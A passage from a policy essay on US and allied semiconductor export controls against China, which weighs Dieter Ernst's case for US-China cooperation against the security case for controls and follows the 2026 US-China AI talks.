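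Supporters of allied controls argue that China has few countries to turn to. *China's Approach in Mitigating Chip Supply Chain Disruptions* (2023), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, attributes 39 percent of the chip supply chain's value to the United States and 53 percent to Japan, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan combined, which leaves 8 percent for China and everyone else. The MIT Center for International Studies argues that Washington cannot slow China's technological development much without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment, and that it has already won some cooperation, notably from Japan.

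A country's share of the value does not determine whether it holds a chokepoint, however. Hillrichs and Wölfl, in *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, find that China has been one of the three dominant exporters of finished chips since the early 2010s, along with Taiwan and Korea. A chokepoint depends on whether Chinese firms can do without a particular step. A blockade works only if China needs the product, every government with a capable supplier forbids its sale, and Chinese firms cannot make a substitute before the intended delay ends.

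ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines meet all of these conditions. ASML is the only supplier, so there is only one government to persuade, and SMIC has been stuck at or near 7 nanometres without the machines. This is the best evidence against the idea that cross-border networks are too complicated to control. A network's complexity may even make it easier to block, if hundreds of companies depend on one machine. But companies in several countries make older lithography machines, etching tools and spare parts, so a single government that keeps allowing sales can undo much of the effect of the others' restrictions.

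### Dutch and Japanese controls

In 2021, a US national commission on AI recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands generally refuse to license advanced chipmaking equipment for China (Institute for Security and Development Policy, 2023). The Biden administration still imposed export controls alone in October 2022, though one official told Reuters that they would lose effectiveness over time if other countries did not join.

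The Dutch and Japanese governments were reluctant simply to copy the American rules, according to *Silicon Curtain*, an analysis from ETH Zurich. In December, Fortune (2022) reported complaints from countries friendly to the United States that Washington cared more about weakening a rival than about making supply chains resilient. Roberts and Lamp had drawn the same distinction, and the allies had a practical reason to insist on it, because they would gain from more reliable supply while their own exporters bore part of the cost of the rivalry. China also applied pressure, and its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China "won't just swallow this".

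The Netherlands and Japan joined all the same. In June 2023 the Dutch government introduced an export licence requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment it had not previously controlled, relying on an EU provision for public security. Japan announced export licence requirements for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law. According to CSIS, both countries had to use their own laws because the main international agreement on such exports, the Wassenaar Arrangement, requires consensus among its members, including Russia. Adding an item can also take three years, and the agreement's founding document forbids measures directed against a particular state.

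The allied controls are still narrower than the American ones. The Dutch and Japanese rules apply to listed machines, whereas the American rules can also cover unlisted parts going to advanced Chinese factories. As of March 2025, CSIS found no allied equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or of the ban on Americans' support for advanced Chinese chip plants. It also found that no ally had publicly put Chinese AI and chip companies under controls like those of the Entity List. CSIS attributes these gaps only partly to the law, since most of the allies could do more under existing legislation. It also doubts both their willingness and their capacity to enforce the controls they have.

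Money is one likely reason for the unwillingness. The Hoover Institution's *US Allies, Partners, and Friends* (2023) argues that allied controls will not last if cooperation is "just an ongoing cost" to companies that do business with China. Partners need to gain something too. The US decision to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China probably made the bargain look worse to the Dutch government, since ASML was still barred from selling its best machines to China.

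### South Korea and Taiwan

Korean and Taiwanese companies could lose more than their customers, because they also own factories in China. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi, and TSMC makes older types of processors in Nanjing. The Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* predicted that the American controls would affect foreign-owned plants in China as well as the leading chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. Memory plants constantly need new tools and parts, so a strict ban would have made these factories obsolete within a few years.

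Washington therefore exempted the Korean and Taiwanese plants for a year in October 2022. It later made the exemptions open-ended, then replaced them with annual licences in 2025. Ernst had expected decoupling to remain "porous" because of powerful interests in the United States. These exceptions were made for allied companies, a possibility that his June 2020 commentary does not mention. Annual licences also give Washington leverage over the companies, which it would lose if they closed the plants.

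South Korea holds a chokepoint in high-bandwidth memory, so a Korean refusal to join the controls would matter a great deal. Taiwan has gone further towards the American position. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission for the kind of sales the United States had stopped five years earlier.

### China's mineral controls

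China has chokepoints of its own. Bean and Kuehn, in *Building Resilient Supply Chains*, noted in August 2024 that most chip inputs came from the United States and its allies but that China controlled some of the minerals. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets and motors of precision machinery. It had also been preparing laws that would let it use this position. CSIS counted at least five Chinese laws on economic security since 2020, and found that the latest rules included several powers modeled on American ones, such as a counterpart to the Entity List and the ability to control goods outside China.

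In late September 2025 the Trump administration extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which added over 20,000 companies, according to The Wire China (2025). On 9 October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. By the end of October the two presidents had agreed on a truce, under which China suspended its new mineral rules and the United States suspended its extension of the Entity List, both for a year.

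So China used a chokepoint of its own to win a concession on export controls, the policy that American chokepoints were supposed to protect. This counts against the strongest version of the case for allied controls, in which the United States and its partners hold nearly all the important chokepoints. But it gives Ernst's side only limited support, because a government whose factories have just been threatened with a magnet shortage has good reason to look for other suppliers. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *US Tariffs Spawn New Global Chip Supply Chain Model* describes Chinese companies responding to American controls in much the same way, by building supply chains that avoid restricted technology.

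The Chinese rule would also have reached well beyond the United States. A Dutch or Japanese equipment maker whose machines contained Chinese rare earths could have needed Beijing's permission to supply a customer in Korea, much as TSMC had needed Washington's permission to supply Huawei.

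## Ernst's case for cooperation and the security case against it

Ernst wanted the United States and China to cooperate instead of fighting a technology war, but he used "cooperation" for three different things: trade in chips, with a place for Chinese firms in the supply chain; joint research, with scientists moving between the two countries' laboratories; and shared rules to limit the harm that AI does. A government can want one of these without the others. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons by treaty while Western export controls still restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union.

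### China's place in the chip supply chain

Ernst made the case for trade in *China's bold strategy for semiconductors*, drawing on policy documents and interviews with industry experts based in China. In 2016, China made and exported more electronics than any other country, and it accounted for nearly a third of world demand for integrated circuits, the chips in phones and computers. It produced less than 13 percent of the chips it needed, so its imports came to about 29 percent of world demand. Chips had overtaken crude oil as its biggest import.

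Ernst called this imbalance unsustainable. The Chinese government had already published two plans, in June 2014 and May 2015, to correct it by gradually replacing imports. Large investments backed the plans, as did policies on procurement, standards, patents and competition. Ernst thought the plans had a real chance of success, and that prospect made many people in the United States and Asia fear a zero-sum game. If Chinese factories supplied another tenth of domestic demand, for example, foreign suppliers would lose sales worth about 3 percent of the world market, unless the market grew.

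But Chinese chip firms were still far behind the leaders. Ernst concluded that bringing China into the supply chain made more sense than ever, for the established firms as well as for China. He presumably meant that China could not progress quickly without foreign technology, and that foreign firms could expect many more years of sales.

This shows that both sides would gain for a time, but not that the gains would last. A government that wants to replace imports can use cooperation to do it because suppliers learn from the companies they serve, as Ernst's own work with Kim explains. Although Ernst did not intend this use of the figures, they also show that a country that imports 87 percent of its chips is very vulnerable as well as a valuable customer.

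### Joint research and shared rules

By May 2018 the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese students and researchers because it feared they might pass on trade secrets. Ernst called the American response to China's rise "myopic and self-destructive" and argued for all three kinds of cooperation. He thought American companies needed Chinese customers and American researchers needed Chinese colleagues. He mentions that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence postponed its 2017 meeting because the date clashed with Chinese New Year. He also argued that China needed foreign AI technology and a model for governing data. Fewer than a dozen of its universities had advanced AI programmes, compared with many dozens in the United States, and it had almost no privacy protection.

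Ernst expected political tension to stifle official cooperation on research and governance. He therefore asked research institutions and companies to set up "alternative channels for international AI governance" to deal with lost jobs and unequal wages, the concentration of economic power, and the erosion of privacy. He did not explain who would take part or how anyone would enforce what they agreed. Companies are also an odd choice for dealing with the concentration of economic power, because the largest AI companies would have to limit their own power.

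These harms may not require an agreement between Washington and Beijing. China can pass a privacy law, and the United States can retrain workers, without the other's consent. Shared rules matter more when a country that restrains itself alone would be at a disadvantage, as with autonomous weapons, or when an accident in one country can harm the other. Ernst's commentary mentions neither risk. He thought at the time that general AI, able to do the full range of human mental tasks, was decades away, which may explain the omission.

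In 2020, Ernst asked more of governments. In his April article for the South China Morning Post, he wanted the United States to support the rule of law in international trade again. He wanted China to stop assuming that it could progress in AI only through zero-sum competition, and to protect foreign companies from having to hand over technology. He was concerned about policies on compulsory licensing, cybersecurity certification and restrictive government procurement. By June, he was criticizing leaders in both countries for zero-sum thinking. He wrote that both "America First" and China's attempts to wall off its AI industry would hurt progress in AI.

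Ernst did not blame the conflict on America alone, and his request for safeguards is practical. But the safeguards address the complaint that China takes foreign companies' technology unfairly, not the security concern. An American official who worries about what the Chinese army might do with a chip would still worry if China had paid full price for it.

His reasons also support different kinds of cooperation. Micron's revenue in China is a reason to sell memory chips there, but it has no bearing on privacy rules. The growing number of good Chinese researchers is a reason to hold joint conferences and admit students. It is only indirectly a reason to sell chips, because researchers with too little computing power have less to contribute. The harms of AI are a reason for rules, whether or not the two countries trade. Only Ernst's argument about trust connects trade, research and rules. He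 thought that trade conflict would sour relations and so prevent official work on research and rules.

### The security case for controls

The case for withholding advanced chips from China rests on three premises:

1. AI chips have military uses.
2. In such a technology, the size of a country's lead matters more than what both sides gain from trade.
3. China will pursue self-reliance whatever the United States does, so American restraint would not preserve the trade for long.

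If these hold, the United States should keep its best chips from China even though its own companies lose money. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, gave an influential official version of this argument in September, three weeks before the Biden administration announced its controls.

Sullivan said that advances in computing were driving military modernisation as well as science and economic growth. He also said that the controls the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia that year had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

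Ernst's texts contain no reply to this premise. In June 2020 he reported the new American rule on Chinese companies "known" to have military links. He put "known" in quotation marks, perhaps because he doubted the evidence against some of the companies, but he did not discuss what an army could do with the chips. He knew that AI and defence were connected, since he gave Defense Department projects part of the credit for America's lead. He could have replied that the premise covers only some chips, since most of the trade described in the 2016 paper had nothing to do with AI. That would be a good argument against full decoupling, but not against controls on AI chips.

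American policy had earlier followed what Sullivan called a "sliding scale", which required staying only a couple of generations ahead. He rejected this for advanced logic and memory chips because so many other technologies depend on them. He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in those chips.

A simple formula shows how far this is from Ernst's view:

*net value of a sale to the United States = American gain − w × Chinese gain*

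Here *w* is the weight that Washington gives to China's gain. At *w* = 0 it considers only its own gain, and at *w* = 1 it counts every gain for China as an equal loss for itself, which is zero-sum competition. Suppose a sale is worth 10 to the United States and 15 to China. Washington would value the sale at 10 if *w* = 0 and at 10 − 15 = −5 if *w* = 1, and it would break even at *w* = 2/3. Ernst presents governments with a choice between cooperation and zero-sum competition, but a government can use a different weight for each product. It might give no weight to China's gain from a washing-machine chip and a lot to China's gain from a chip that can train military AI.

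In April 2020, Ernst wrote in the South China Morning Post that technology warfare might hurt the United States even more than China. If so, controls would fail by Sullivan's standard too, because they would shrink the American lead. Like the argument about lost revenue, this is more plausible for a ban on all chips than for a ban on AI chips, because other buyers have been waiting for AI chips.

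Another of Ernst's claims supports Sullivan's position. Ernst wrote that countries with leading-edge AI chips are in the "fast lane", where improvements come quickly and reinforce one another. If so, a country without the chips falls further behind every year, and denying it chips early is more useful than denying them late. Ernst used the point to explain why China wanted its own chip industry, but it is also one of the best reasons for refusing to sell chips to China.

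**Chinese self-reliance.** The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, supports the last premise. Its *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes a Chinese leadership that hopes to become self-sufficient and immune to what it sees as technological containment. Ernst mostly agrees. The plans he analysed in 2016 predate Trump's restrictions, and in June 2020 he wrote that China's leaders had long taken the risk of them into account.

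That last remark makes the words "whatever the United States does" hard to test, because China may have been preparing for American action it expected. Ernst replies that the restrictions speed up the process. He expected Huawei to respond to its ban by trying harder to become self-reliant and by buying from suppliers in Europe and elsewhere in Asia. Chinese commentators took a similar view of further controls in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Beijing's purchasing rules for chips also encourage self-reliance, and Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24* traces some of them to a pilot scheme in Shanghai.

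China could have wanted self-reliance all along and still have moved faster because of the controls. A long-standing desire for self-reliance would make the controls seem less harmful, but it would not show that they work. They could even shorten the lead they are meant to protect if they cause China to build a competitive chip industry sooner.

### How much cooperation the security case allows

Sullivan's position was less hostile to cooperation than his remark about the lead suggests. In the same speech, he called attracting the world's best scientists an advantage that was America's to lose, and listed measures to ease immigration for science students and researchers. Ernst had objected to restrictions on such people in 2018. But recruiting Chinese scientists differs from working with Chinese laboratories, because the United States keeps most of what its recruits discover. Sullivan also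 supported talks between governments. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he later summed up the Biden administration's approach as "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict.

The Trump administration has defended an American lead in AI on somewhat different grounds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American AI laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that the United States did not want to decouple from China and needed only to "de-risk".

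Bessent described the H200, which China could still buy under licence, as Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. Selling a rival the second-best chip while keeping the best is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. Both administrations wanted a lead but disagreed about how much of it to give up for sales. McGuire and Bresnick, who opposed the H200 decision, were closer to Sullivan. Ernst's argument about American revenue is more relevant to this dispute than to whether the United States should have controls at all.

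### The 2026 talks on AI

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI under Biden, but with different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China seemed to treat those talks as a way to stabilise relations in general, much like earlier talks on climate. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Ernst's 2018 idea of cooperation was closer to the Chinese one.

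Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump and Xi agreed on new talks in Beijing in May 2026, and that officials held an AI dialogue just before the leaders met again in Washington in September. After the September summit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

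Chip policy moved the other way on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department announced tighter rules on AI chips for overseas data centres. Johnson (2026) says in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rules included licence requirements for five more countries. They took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day and still agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and said this had "nothing to do with competition".

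This is fairly good evidence that governments can discuss shared rules without freer trade in chips. It also counts against Ernst's 2018 expectation that tension would stifle official work on governance, though he was writing about the years just ahead and has no known writing on the 2026 talks. Supporters of controls can reasonably say that Washington did not have to sell China its best chips to talk with it about safety.

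It is unclear how much the conversation achieved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI, but it mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific meeting that he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) had warned that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds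 and follow up on decisions.

Ernst's argument about trust could still be right about deeper agreements. Inspecting each other's AI systems would require far more trust between the United States and China than an incident channel, which requires little more than someone to answer a message. Nobody knows whether Beijing would have agreed to more if the chip rules had not taken effect that day.

The subjects may also be harder to separate in negotiations. According to a May 2026 analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two countries' trade teams were the main coordinators of the AI talks, and the agenda would probably include export controls. China could then ask for chips in return for safety commitments. That would connect trade with shared rules, as Ernst did, but through bargaining instead of trust. It would also give Washington a reason to keep some controls so that it could trade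 them away.

Joint research has received less official attention. The closest thing to Ernst's 2018 proposal was a meeting in Beijing in August. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that one aim of the meeting was to explore collaboration in AI. Think tanks and Chinese government agencies took part, whereas Ernst had wanted researchers and companies to act because governments would not.
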